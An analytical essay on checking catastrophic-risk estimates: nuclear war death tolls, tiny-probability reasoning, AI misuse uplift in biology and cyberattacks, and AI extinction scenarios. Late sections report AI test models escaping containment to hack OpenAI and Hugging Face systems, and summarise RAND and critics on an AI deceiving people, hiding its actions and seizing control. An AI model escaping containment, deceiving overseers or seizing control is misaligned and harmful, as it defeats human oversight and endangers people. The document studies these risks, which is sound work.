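
The two curves give different death tolls for larger bombs. On a clear day, a 1-megaton explosion 5 kilometres up could fatally burn people in the open as far as 13 kilometres away. The overpressure at that distance is only about 1.5 pounds per square inch, so the overpressure curve predicts almost no deaths there. For one warhead over each of the 46 bases, the overpressure curve gives 300,000 deaths and the heat curve gives 1.85 million. A weighted average with 20% on the heat curve gives about 600,000.

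Two methods can both reproduce a past event and still give estimates that differ sixfold for a new one. The warhead in the example has about 67 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and no warhead that large has hit a city. A reviewer should ask how much the new case differs from those the method has been tested on.

The heat curve's highest estimate also exceeds the population it covers. The curve gives 5.3 to 6.4 million deaths if 7 to 16 one-megaton warheads explode around each base, but only about six million people live within ten miles of the bases, and the calculation ignores deaths farther out. The excess may be rounding, but even the lower figure means that nearly nine in ten of those people die. The estimate should be labeled "bounding".

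The overpressure curve sometimes gives the higher death estimate. In an attack with seven smaller warheads per base, exploding at about 2 kilometres, it gives 1.6 million deaths, while the heat curve gives 0.4 million. An analyst who tested the curves on only one kind of attack would draw the wrong conclusion about which is more cautious.

### Deaths in mass fires

At Hiroshima, fire burned nearly everything flammable within about 2 kilometres, and about half of the people in that area died. Blast distances grow with the cube root of a bomb's yield. A 1-megaton bomb has about 67 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and the cube root of 67 is about 4, so its fire would reach about 8 kilometres if fire distances grew at the same rate as blast distances. The fire could spread farther, because the heat of a large explosion starts fires beyond the area of heavy blast damage.

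In 1986 the physicist Theodore Postol argued that these fires would merge into a single huge one, and that people deep inside it would have no time to get out. Daugherty and colleagues used his argument to build a model with three zones:

- more than 2 kilometres inside the edge of the fire, everybody dies;
- in the outer 2 kilometres, half die and a third are badly injured, roughly as at Hiroshima;
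- beyond the fire, death rates depend on overpressure, as in the older model.

This makes the average death rate higher in a large fire than in a small one. In a fire with a radius of 12 kilometres, the inner zone has a radius of 10 kilometres. The death rate is 100% inside that zone and 50% outside it. If people live at the same density throughout, the inner zone contains 10² ÷ 12², or 69%, of the people in the fire. The average death rate is then 0.69 × 100% + 0.31 × 50%, or about 85%. A fire with a radius of 2 kilometres has no inner zone, so its death rate is 50%.

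For 1-megaton explosions over the centres of the 100 largest American urban areas, the overpressure model gives 14 million deaths. Daugherty and colleagues calculate 23, 42 and 56 million for fires with radii of 8, 12 and 15 kilometres. As far as they knew, virtually all government calculations had used the overpressure model, so they considered earlier estimates of blast and burn deaths "probably low by a large factor". Scouras suggests in *Reflections* that the gap arose because military planners had studied the effects they relied on to destroy targets, and fire wasn't one of the main ones.

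That judgement is only probable, because the 100% death rate in the inner zone is an assumption about a kind of fire that nobody has seen. The radius is also uncertain, with a 1983 estimate ranging from 4 to 14 kilometres. The lowest values were for very blast-resistant concrete buildings, which Daugherty and colleagues set aside as untypical of American cities. The doubts about whether a modern city would produce a firestorm, which are so important for soot estimates, apply here too. If cities do burn that way, both the immediate deaths and the later famine increase, so an analyst shouldn't vary the two independently.

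### The range from 13 to 34 million

The main attack in the 1986 study, published in an Institute of Medicine symposium volume, is on the entire American nuclear force. It uses 2,839 warheads, with a total yield of 1,342 megatons, against 1,215 targets. These include 1,016 missile silos, their 100 launch-control centres, 34 bomber and tanker bases, naval bases, weapons stores and command posts. Multiplying out the published list of targets and warheads gives exactly these totals, so the study passes the first check.

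Daugherty and colleagues estimated 13 to 34 million deaths, or 25 to 64 million casualties counting the badly injured and seriously ill. They assumed that half the population had a protection factor of 3 and half a factor of 10. The table gives deaths in millions. The range for each cause reflects the winds of different months. The ranges for the totals also reflect different assumptions about the lethal dose and the cancer risk.

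| Cause of death and assumption | Overpressure model | Mass-fire model |
|---|---|---|
| Blast and fire | 7 | 16 |
| Radiation illness, if 450 rads kills half | 5–6 | 4–5 |
| Radiation illness, if 350 rads kills half | 7–8 | 6–7 |
| Radiation illness, if 250 rads kills half | 9–14 | 8–12 |
| Later cancers, low risk per dose | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| Later cancers, high risk per dose | 4–8 | 3–7 |
| Total | 13–28 | 20–34 |

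Changing only the blast model adds 9 million deaths from blast and fire but just 6 or 7 million to the total, because some of those people would otherwise have died of radiation. Changing two inputs together shows effects that changing each one alone would miss. In the overpressure model, the choice of month changes the deaths from radiation illness by only about a million if 450 rads kills half the people exposed, but by 5 million if 250 rads does.

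The study also shows why worst cases for separate parts shouldn't be added. February winds gave the most deaths from attacks on the silos and August winds the fewest, while for every other class of target it was the other way round. Adding up the highest figure for each class gives about 41 million, and adding up the lowest gives 10.5 million. The whole attack has a narrower range because all its fallout travels on the same winds. (Separate attacks would also kill some of the same people, which makes the sum of the highest figures too large.)

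The low end of the range is close to the high end of the Defense Department's range, which was 16.3 million. The department used the overpressure model and the 450-rad value, ignored cancer, and left out most of the command posts, weapons stores and naval ports. It also used March winds, which are bad for people downwind of the silos, but this only partly offset the choices that lowered its estimate.

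The two calculations can be compared more directly for the silos alone. With similar shelter, the 450-rad value and cancer deaths left out, the department got 5.6 million deaths and the 1986 study got 4.9 million. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence that the fallout model is right, because Daugherty and colleagues took both the model and the wind data from the department.

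The sixth step would work better as a model intercomparison, in which several teams run their own models on identical inputs. The National Academies committee recommends a series of these for nuclear war, one for each stage from ignition to food supply. The models at each stage would receive prescribed inputs covering the range of results from the stage before, so researchers could see how much disagreement each stage adds. The NRC did something similar on a small scale when it put the 1982 release into SOARCA's model.

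### Listing the omissions

The last step is a list of what the estimate leaves out. For the 1986 study, it might look like this:

| Left out of the estimate | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Civilian airports to which bombers disperse in a crisis | Too low |
| Starvation, disease and exposure after the attack | Too low, perhaps by half or more |
| Cooling from soot | Too low |
| Warheads that fail or miss | Too high |
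| People who leave target areas before the attack | Probably too high |
| Treatment for radiation illness | Slightly too high |

Daugherty and colleagues name the first two themselves. They note that American bombers moved to 40 civilian airports, many near large cities, during the Cuban missile crisis. They also warn that indirect deaths could equal or exceed direct ones.

The reviewer should estimate at least roughly how much each omission changes the toll, because three omissions in each direction don't necessarily cancel out. If a fifth of the warheads failed, the toll might fall by about a fifth, whereas starvation and disease could double it. In this case, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

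That conclusion applies to the hypothetical attack of 1986. The United States now has 450 silos instead of about a thousand, so the estimate of 13 to 34 million does not apply to a war today.

### Deaths, collapse or extinction

People who argue about whether a nuclear war could "end humanity" often have different outcomes in mind. Scouras points out that some nuclear wars would kill 10,000 people or fewer and others a billion or more, and that only some would destroy the United States as a political entity. An estimate for one of these outcomes is little help in judging the others.

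For an estimate of human extinction, a good first check is the physical upper limit on the damage. Suppose that 14,000 warheads, more than the world now has, each yield a megaton, which is several times a realistic average. A 1-megaton explosion can knock down most houses over about 155 square kilometres. If none of these areas overlapped, they would cover about 2.2 million square kilometres, or 1.5% of the world's land. Assuming everyone in them died, an attacker who spread the warheads perfectly could kill a large share of the people in cities, but billions live elsewhere.

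Fallout doesn't pass this test so easily. A simple model gives about 8,000 square kilometres in which a 1-megaton explosion at ground level produces more than 100 rads an hour. For 14,000 warheads, that comes to 112 million square kilometres, or about 75% of all land. Someone who divides by the whole surface of the Earth, oceans included, gets a comforting 22%, which is a mistake in the denominator. The bound therefore doesn't rule extinction out, and the case against it has to rest on more realistic inputs:

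- Most warheads are much smaller than a megaton, and many would explode too high to produce heavy local fallout.
- The targets would be in a few countries, so many fallout zones would overlap while most of the Southern Hemisphere would get little.
- At the edge of the zone, the decay rule gives about 340 rads to a person who stands outdoors from the first hour to the end of the second week. In a wooden house with a protection factor of 3, the dose is about 115, which few people would die of.

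Famine could kill people whom blast and fallout would not reach. But even under the estimate of more than 5 billion deaths from starvation, about 1.4 billion people would survive. Several people who have studied the question think there is less than a 1% chance that a full-scale nuclear war with today's arsenals would directly cause extinction, and some put the chance far lower.

Some also argue that direct extinction is the wrong thing to measure. A war could destroy industry and international cooperation, bring lasting dictatorships to power, or leave the survivors less able to deal with the next disaster. Others expect people to keep the most important basic technologies and recover the rest fairly quickly. Both sides have hardly any evidence, because modern society has never collapsed worldwide. The estimate for direct extinction can be very low while the estimate for permanent damage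 is high, so quoting the first as if it covered the second leaves out most of the dispute.

The answer also depends on which weapons the analyst counts. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. One argument for taking future arsenals seriously is that the United States and China could each afford more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles if they spent as large a share of their income on arms as the United States did in the 1950s, though this doesn't show that they are likely to build that many. Weapons designed for longer-lasting fallout could make land uninhabitable for months or years, but no government would gain a military advantage by covering neutral countries with fallout.

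Using different kinds of weapons together may matter more. A government losing an all-out war might also release engineered diseases after hospitals and laboratories have stopped working. An estimate that covers only nuclear weapons is therefore too low for the whole war.

A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year adds up to a 63% chance over a century. Scouras objects to such calculations because the yearly risk won't stay constant, and he distrusts projections of a decade or more. His objection is a reason to widen the range in both directions, since the risk could rise as well as fall.

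### When the calculated probability is tiny

One calculation puts the chance that nuclear war will cause human extinction at about 6 in a trillion per year. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, have given a figure about 600,000 times higher. The calculation assumes a one-in-a-million chance that humanity dies out if food runs short, based on a typical mammal species lasting about a million years. A critic objected that this lifespan reflects the risk of extinction under ordinary conditions, not during a famine.

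Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why one doubtful step matters so much here. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. Then:

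P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the result.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. Neither figure measures errors in risk assessments, but many assessments have numerous steps where something can go wrong. One safety analysis for a particle collider on Long Island had about 30 such steps. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, while the analysis put the danger below 2 in a billion per year.

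An estimate can be wrong in its arithmetic, its model or its underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin, who did not know that radioactive decay heats the Earth, calculated that it was 20 to 40 million years old, which is far too young. Cautious inputs would not have corrected Kelvin's estimate or the bomb designers', because neither calculation had an input for the process it left out.

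Extremely small estimates are the most sensitive to possible flaws in the reasoning behind them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a disaster. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the argument for that figure is only one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is also one in a billion. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

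The argument doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, or that any other particular risk is high. The revised figure depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the calculation is wrong, which usually nobody knows. The table varies only that chance, keeping the calculated risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
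|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Finding a flaw in a safety argument does not show that the activity is dangerous. The collider on Long Island had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that its safety case was incomplete. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would have been alive to observe any other outcome. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

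Very small probabilities can also still be justified under this argument. A lottery company can trust a figure of one in ten million because the mechanism is simple and the company runs the draw repeatedly. A small possibility of error hardly changes an ordinary estimate, such as a 10% chance. If a calculation gives near-certain doom, the same possibility lowers the estimate.

Additional arguments can reduce the chance that a flaw matters, provided they don't all depend on the same assumption. A 2008 analysis that Mangano co-wrote gave three reasons not to fear black holes from the Geneva collider. They should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and then similar ones from cosmic rays would already have become trapped in the Earth. If they were stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers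 can still see. If three arguments are independent and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all fail is one in a million, but if they all depend on an assumption that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, that chance can't fall below one in a thousand.

Ord and colleagues also recommend two competing teams, one to assess the risk and the other to try to show that it is serious. If an estimate predicts smaller and more frequent accidents too, they suggest comparing those predictions with the record of past accidents.

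Suppose there is a 10% chance that the calculation putting the risk of extinction by nuclear war at 6 in a trillion is wrong, and that the yearly risk in that case is one in a million. The combined estimate is then about one in ten million, roughly 17,000 times the original. For it to reach the superforecasters' figure of nearly 4 in a million with the same 10% chance of error, the yearly risk if the calculation is wrong would have to be about 1 in 28,000. Anyone who accepts 1 in 28,000 needs to give reasons for it beyond the possibility of a mistake.

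## Estimating the harm from misuse of AI

A leak can start by accident, but misuse starts with somebody who wants to do harm, so this version of the chain begins with people. For harm over a year, it is:

expected harm = people who would try × chance of success without AI × uplift × harm per success × share not stopped by safeguards or public defences

Uplift here means a person's chance of success with an AI system divided by their chance without one. An uplift of 1 means the system makes no difference. The chance without AI limits the uplift, because no chance can exceed 100%. If one attempt in five already succeeds without AI, the uplift can't be more than 5. Safeguards are measures the AI developer takes, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Public defences are measures taken by anyone else, such as a bank's fraud checks or disease control.

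### People whom the model refuses

Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud and 5% of them succeed. Each success is worth $200,000, but banks recover the money half the time. The annual loss is then $5 million. (These numbers are invented.) Now an AI system appears that triples a fraudster's chance of success, and its safeguards turn away 80% of the fraudsters who try to use it. Multiplying straight along the chain gives:

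1,000 × 5% × 3 × $200,000 × 20% × 50% = $3 million

This estimate is less than the $5 million lost before the system existed, so the calculation must be wrong. It leaves out fraud by the 800 people whom the system refuses, who carry on without AI. Forty of them succeed, as do 30 of the 200 who get past the safeguards. These 70 successes cost $7 million after the banks have recovered half of the losses.

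AI therefore adds $2 million a year in harm with the safeguards and would add $10 million without them. The analyst should apply the reduction from safeguards only to the harm that AI adds, but apply the reduction from public defences to all the harm.

### Which factors have data

Researchers can use past cyberattacks to estimate the harm per successful attack. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that one worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) did about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and another did about $10 billion. They think worse versions of the same attacks could plausibly have done about $100 billion. There is no comparable series of events for deliberate epidemics.

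Data on the chance of success without AI is incomplete. Criminals rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks, so the known cases are a biased sample. Researchers can measure how much AI helps attackers in experiments, but the models tested are usually out of date by the time the results appear.

The number of people who would try is even harder to estimate. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a year of investigations by the AI developer Anthropic into people who used AI for attacks. Such records are valuable, but they can include only people who were caught.

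A count of today's attempts also leaves out people who don't try because they expect to fail. Halstead and Righetti point out that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when doing so was easier, and that states carried out the recent major attacks. If AI made worms easy again, many people might start releasing them again. That history is weak evidence of how many people would want to start an epidemic.

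### A forecast with and without mitigation

Analysts ask experts when nobody can run an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without assuming anything about AI and then under several assumptions.

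| Supposition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five expert teams on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a certain virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for genetic material | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, mitigation cuts the total risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. Because 0.3% of the risk exists without AI, the part that AI adds falls from 0.95 percentage points to 0.1. An analyst who leaves out mitigation therefore overstates the total risk about threefold and AI's contribution more than ninefold. The 0.4% isn't comparable with the 1.5%, because the experts gave those answers for different abilities.

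The 0.4% doesn't show what the safeguards would achieve alone. Companies that make genetic material would also check orders from people who don't use AI, which could lower the baseline too.

At 100,000 deaths per event, a 1.25% annual chance means an expected 1,250 deaths a year, and a 0.4% chance means 400. Both are minimums, because 100,000 was only the threshold. The experts were forecasting deaths in a world where health authorities respond, so reducing these figures again for disease control would count that response twice.

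The supposition in the second row soon came true. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team on the virology test, which most participants hadn't expected until after 2030. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a later survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, whose median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, rather than the 1.5% in the second row. The survey question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the forecast, if anything.

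The panels were different, so the comparison isn't exact. Perhaps the first group overrated what a test score implies about epidemics, or the second group hadn't taken the score into account. I lean towards the first explanation, but we can't tell from the surveys which is right. The middle half of the answers in the later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. That survey also counted accidents such as laboratory leaks, so even its 0.3% is too high as an estimate of misuse.

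### Testing an assumed uplift in the laboratory

Parry's team ran their survey alongside the largest public experiment on uplift in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work out how to do five laboratory tasks without a teacher. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

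Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes, the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial found no significant difference, but this doesn't show that AI provided no uplift.

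The team got a more informative figure from an analysis they added afterwards, which pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It gives an uplift of about 1.4 for a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% chance that AI helps at all. The people with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

If an analyst has assumed that AI makes a novice ten times as likely to succeed at such a task, the trial is a good reason to lower that figure, at least for the models it used. An assumption of no uplift is probably too low, although the trial doesn't rule it out.

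She should also not multiply by the uplift once for each task. Three tasks at 1.42 each would give a combined uplift of 2.9, and three at the upper limit of 2.62 would give 18. But Hong and colleagues estimate an uplift of 1.32 for completing the core sequence, with an upper limit of 2.35.

The trial has several limitations as evidence about misuse. The team supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, which makes success look easier than it would be for someone working alone. On the other hand, the participants were all beginners, could work only during the sessions, and had just four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may be unsuitable as a worst-case estimate.

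The models also date from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Parry's respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. It's hard to know how much to trust these forecasts, because forecasters have recently been wrong in both directions. AI did well on the virology test years earlier than they expected, but they overestimated how many people with AI would succeed in the 2025 trial, predicting 27%. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%.

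### Computer tasks and laboratory tasks

An experiment on a computer can give a very different answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That interval begins almost exactly where the laboratory experiment's ends. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted.

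The two results are compatible because Zhang measured whether people could solve problems on a screen, while Hong's team measured whether they could also make the solution work in the laboratory. Applying 4.16 to the whole chain gives an estimate 2.9 times as high as applying 1.42. The larger figure suits only steps that consist of finding or working out information. If the project also needs practical skill, the hardest practical step may still stop most people.

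Even a large increase in laboratory success needn't raise the total risk in proportion. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a new trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median forecast probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success only roughly doubled the forecast risk.

This makes sense if most of the risk comes from elsewhere. Suppose novices account for a third of the 0.3%, and accidents and skilled people who need no help account for the rest. Multiplying the novices' third by 5 gives:

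0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%

Nobody asked the respondents for such a split, so the third is only a guess that fits their answer. But an analyst who multiplied the entire 0.3% by 5 would get 1.5%, more than twice what the respondents expected.

### A model of cyber harm

Computer crime happens every day, so analysts have more to count. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates annual damage in dollars:

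damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The team built the estimates in stages:

1. They estimated all four quantities for a world without useful AI, from figures published by police forces, government agencies and security companies. A specialist reviewed each model.
2. They split an attack into the steps that it needs and multiplied the chances of getting through each one.
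3. They chose two public tests of hacking skill to stand for the ability of an AI system.
4. Experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a system that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Nine people did this for attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, an AI model played the part of five invented experts.
5. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the answers, taking all the values in each round from one expert to preserve any correlation between them.

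The small-business scenario concerns ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The team estimated that about 700 criminal groups and individuals work with the main ransomware operators. After they had narrowed this down by skill, type of victim and style of attack, about ten groups remained, with a range from 1 to 40. They estimated 200 attempts a year for each group, after three rough methods had given 150, 350 and 400. With a success rate of about 10%, these values imply:

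10 × 200 × 10% = 200 successful attacks a year

The team labels several of these inputs as its own assumptions. One source reported 493 million ransomware attempts worldwide in 2022. That would be about 160,000 attempts per criminal, compared with about 35 based on the team's figures for successful attacks. The source had probably counted every malicious email, or even every automated scan. An analyst who combined the number of attempts from a source like that with the 10% success rate from another would overestimate the damage by a factor of several thousand.

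In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, they appeared to lower it, but this seems to be partly an artefact. The AI-simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the mean.

For attacks on small businesses, Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with real people, who expected much larger increases in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers, which seems right to me, though the models can still help show which assumption two people disagree about.

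The estimates are too high because the models give attackers unrestricted use of the AI system and leave out anything defenders do in response. Murray and colleagues defend these choices by arguing that determined people can still get around safeguards and that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. These reasons justify making only a small correction for each factor, but they don't justify leaving either out.

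Other omissions make the estimates too low. Experts find it hard to allow for rare, enormous losses when they estimate an average. The multiplication also gives zero for an attack that nobody attempts today, however large the uplift. For such an attack, the analyst has to directly estimate the number of attackers and their chance of success with AI.

Halstead and Righetti's model of computer worms has a similar structure, with parts for capability, willingness and damage. They suppose AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers do the hardest part of the work, and that anybody can download the system without safeguards. Expected damage from the first major attack then rises by roughly $1–10 billion a year. The median respondents in their survey thought safeguards would reduce the risk, but individuals disagreed about how much, and several thought skilled attackers would get around them.

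That survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round, and it predates Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is much better at this kind of work. The studies in this field also aren't fully independent. Righetti helped write the laboratory trial report as well, and the Forecasting Research Institute was a partner in the worm survey.

### Tests with the safeguards switched off

When AI developers release a major new model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it. In 2026, system cards and reports from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have included tests of models with some safeguards removed, because when a model refuses to answer, testers can't tell whether it could have.

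Such a test measures what a model can do for somebody who has got past the safeguards, which corresponds to the unmitigated case for a gas leak. For a model that anybody can download, this is also close to the realistic case, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. If the developer controls access, the analyst still has to estimate how many people would get past the safeguards.

A model's score on a test run without safeguards doesn't measure harm. The model may have succeeded in a simulation where nobody was defending the target, and a high score doesn't indicate how many people would attempt the same thing. The score isn't a reliable upper limit either, because testers don't always get the best out of a model. In Zhang's study, the models often did better alone than the novices using them.

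*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) calls for regulators to require developers to report the uplift that their models could provide. It would be useful for developers to report this uplift both with safeguards on and with them off. The difference would measure how much the safeguards reduce uplift, which analysts otherwise have to guess.

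The share of harmful requests that a filter blocks can be very different from the share of people it stops, so an estimator has to check which one the developer measured. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, the attempts may not be independent, and the developer may close the account long before the hundredth.

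### When containment failed

Testers who remove safeguards usually rely on containment, which means running the model where it can't reach the outside world. Containment failed at OpenAI in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls that separated them from the internet, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

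Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm* explains that the testers had reduced the models' refusals to measure their maximum ability, and had counted on containment to make up for it. Monitoring, another layer of protection, didn't help. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI commissioned an outside review from two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the review covered only 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the day of the alert.

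An analyst assessing this test beforehand might have assumed perfect containment and therefore put the danger at zero.

Assuming that each safeguard has a small chance of failing is better, but the failures may not be independent. Suppose refusals fail once in 100 tests and containment also fails once in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both happen together once in 10,000 tests. Removing the refusals raises that to one in 100. If the model is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, which is the ability the test was meant to measure, containment may fail more often than that. Because the containment failure rate depends on the model's ability, the analyst can't take it from tests of weaker models.

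The misuse chain also doesn't cover this incident. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to attack Hugging Face, so the chain's figure for the number of people who would try is zero. Harm from AI systems that act against their developers' wishes needs a separate estimate, and so do the extinction scenarios that start from such behaviour.

One failure doesn't give a failure rate, because that would require knowing how many similar tests ended safely. It does rule out giving safeguards full credit by default. An analyst can include the doubt as a probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the risk was 0.4% with mitigation and 1.25% without it. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the mitigation fails completely, her estimate is:

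0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 1.25% = 0.57%

With a 50% chance of failure, it is about 0.83%.

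## Estimating the risk of human extinction from AI

The misuse chain doesn't cover harm that an AI system does on its own initiative. In the most extreme scenario, the system kills everybody. People who argue about that scenario often confuse whether an AI system could kill everybody if it tried with how likely one is to try and succeed.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a scenario that would disprove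 this, which had to involve the death of every human being and not just the collapse of civilisation.

The team considered three routes: nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. For nuclear weapons, they gave the AI all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads and compared the damage with physical ceilings:

- There are too few warheads to hit everybody directly.
- Fires in the places with the most fuel would still produce less ash than the impact that ended the dinosaurs.
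- Fallout couldn't cover all the usable farmland.

They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Most people who have studied nuclear war without AI also think it is very unlikely to kill everyone.

Some of these ceilings are more reliable than others. The ash from the impact that killed the dinosaurs was enough for a mass extinction, but that doesn't show people could survive every smaller amount. The farmland check depends on the size of the warheads. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland, most of it pasture. If each 1-megaton explosion at ground level spreads heavy fallout over 8,000 square kilometres, as in the simple model used earlier for nuclear war, 12,000 explosions would cover 96 million square kilometres, twice the world's farmland. At a more realistic average of 200 kilotons, they would cover about 19 million, less than half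 of the farmland, so the check holds.

For pathogens, Vermeer gives a piece of arithmetic that anyone can repeat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave one in 10,000 alive:

8.2 billion × 0.01% = 820,000 survivors

He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so even this disease would leave well over a hundred times as many survivors as needed. The team still could not rule out extinction by disease. It also concluded that deliberate heating could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, but its report says it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in this (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

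So the hypothesis held up for one of the three routes. RAND found that extinction would be very hard to cause, but did not find it impossible.

The team also worked out what an AI system would need for any of the three routes:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it was doing;
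4. the ability to keep running with no people to maintain it.

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. They also thought that somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The first requirement, that the system have extinction as an objective, may be too strict outside the scenarios they studied. A system that pursued another goal on a vast scale, with no regard for people, might also kill everybody.

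### If an AI system already had control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of. But its main argument is that an AI could first take control as conquerors usually do, by killing only enough people to make the rest give up. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. Once in control, the AI could bring about extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

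A reader objected that losing control to an AI doesn't make nuclear weapons deadlier, and that RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that could cause extinction. The reply was that whoever controls a population can turn one part of it against another, and that the AI would be in no hurry.

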